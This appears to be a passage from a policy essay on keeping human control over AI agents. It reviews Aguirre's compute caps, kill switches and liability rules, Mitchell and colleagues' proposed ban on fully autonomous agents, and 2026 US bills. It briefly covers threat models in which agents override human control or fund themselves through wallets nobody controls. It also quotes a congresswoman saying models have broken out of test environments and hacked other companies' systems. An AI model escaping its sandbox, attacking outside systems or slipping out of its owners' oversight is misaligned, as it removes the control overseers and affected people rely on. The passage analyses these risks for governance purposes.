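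Aguirre does not think a well-intentioned AI would solve the problem. The difference in speed alone could make ownership mean very little. Suppose a company's agents do a week's work every hour. An owner who checks on them once a day is like a chief executive who visits her company about twice a year. The owner has all the shares and can give any order, but she depends on the agents to tell her what needs deciding.

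A corrigible agent could reduce this problem by leaving the most important decisions to its owner and waiting for her answer. She might then keep more power than Aguirre expects, but she would lose business to owners whose agents did not wait. His argument is strongest for agents that resist correction, but competition is the main threat to an owner's power when her agent is obedient.

Superintelligence may also be the wrong place to draw the line. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose varying degrees of control because of far less capable AI, and that this has long been possible. For example, a shopkeeper whose customers all come through a search engine can lose her business when the engine's ranking program changes, and a ban on superintelligence would not protect her.

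### A ban on fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues would set the limit much earlier. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Such an agent could write code that overrides human control. They accept semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, as a better balance of risk and benefit.

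Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to people grow as people give up control. They collected claims about AI agents from product marketing, surveys and news reports, and considered how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For example, a chatbot that gets a fact wrong misleads its reader, but an agent may act on the mistake and then make further decisions that depend on it. More autonomy also benefits users, who have to give the agent less guidance.

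The ban on fully autonomous AI that Mitchell and colleagues propose would depend heavily on what counts as a constraint. Claude Code writes and runs its own code, but a developer could argue that a sealed test environment and an automated checker keep it within predefined limits. Almost anyone could also break the ban, because their example of full autonomy uses only two commands, one that creates code and one that runs it. A hobbyist could connect these to a freely downloadable model.

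Their definition also depends on whether an agent can write new code, not on whether it can earn money. An agent could find customers, deliver logos and pay for its server using only functions that a programmer had written in advance, so it could fund itself without being fully autonomous in their sense. A complete ban on fully autonomous agents would probably prevent agents from redesigning themselves, but it could still let some support themselves.

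### Limits on computing power and stricter liability

Aguirre's proposals target the combination of autonomy, generality and high capability. He gives the details in *Compute accounting technical details* and other appendices to his essay. In his example, governments would ban using more than 10²⁷ operations to train an AI system, or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. A high-end AI chip can perform somewhat more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a system could run on tens of thousands of chips before it reached the per-second limit.

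The United States would first ask companies to pause training above the limit and warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not cooperate. It would then require developers to register training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Large groups of connected chips would stop working without regular authorization from a remote controller. Eventually, an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check the figures, and member countries would restrict sales of advanced chips to non-members.

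Countries that could make their own advanced chips would be best able to defect. A developer could also get around the limit by finding more efficient methods. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years developers could stay within the same limit and build systems that would have needed 32 times as much computing at the start. Aguirre would let the agency lower the limit in response.

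He would also make developers and operators of AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable strictly liable for the harm it causes, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Liability would be joint and several, meaning the victim could collect the full amount from any one of those responsible. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability rules would apply to AI that is weak, narrow or passive, or that its developer can show is safe. This would give companies a financial reason to build tools without banning other kinds of AI. It would be much less effective against anonymous developers, or against a company whose assets are far smaller than the damage it might cause.

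These measures affect an AI's money only indirectly. Aguirre sorts systems into risk tiers by autonomy, generality, intelligence and computing power. A simple trading bot in charge of $100 million could fall into the same tier as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because each is strong in only one respect. Regulators could still ask for more evidence that the bot was safe, since the tier's requirements depend partly on how people use the system.

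An agent with the general knowledge of GPT-4 and the freedom of a trading bot would be in a higher tier. Its developer would have to register it, have independent experts audit it, and show that the risk of major harm was acceptably low. If it also reached expert level, it would need a kill switch that nobody could remove. That could preserve control over a rich agent if someone was still watching it. But an agent that earned a few hundred dollars a week would use far too little computing power to reach Aguirre's limits.

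### The bills before Congress

American politicians have started to propose binding rules, though none of the main bills had become law by early December 2026. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that three proposals in Congress had no date for a vote. They included Kennedy's bill and one from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence.

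*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed bills that were introduced or revised later in the year. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet safety standards that the government sets |
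| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft, would do the most to preserve human control. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". According to Hashim and colleagues, the government could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. It could not use them to require that AI remain a tool elsewhere, because a company could meet an oversight rule for its own research and still sell agents to the public.

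The legislation's sponsors were responding to failures of control that had already happened. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The sponsors' response partly supports Jedlička's view that people push back. But the incidents Jacobs describes were sudden and alarming, and people might not respond the same way to a slow loss of wages and influence.

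Developers abroad and people who build agents from models they have already downloaded would be the hardest to reach. The definition of an advanced model also matters. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Under that definition, someone who gave a wallet to a smaller model would not have counted as a frontier developer.

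None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe deals with who controls an agent's money. The SAFE AI Act could still affect this, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If an anonymous operator launched a self-funding agent that robbed someone, the victim might be able to sue the company that developed the agent's model. That company would then have a reason to stop customers from giving its models wallets that nobody else could control. A developer that lets people download its model would find this much harder, because it cannot cut off the copies.

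The act would almost immediately give the government emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.
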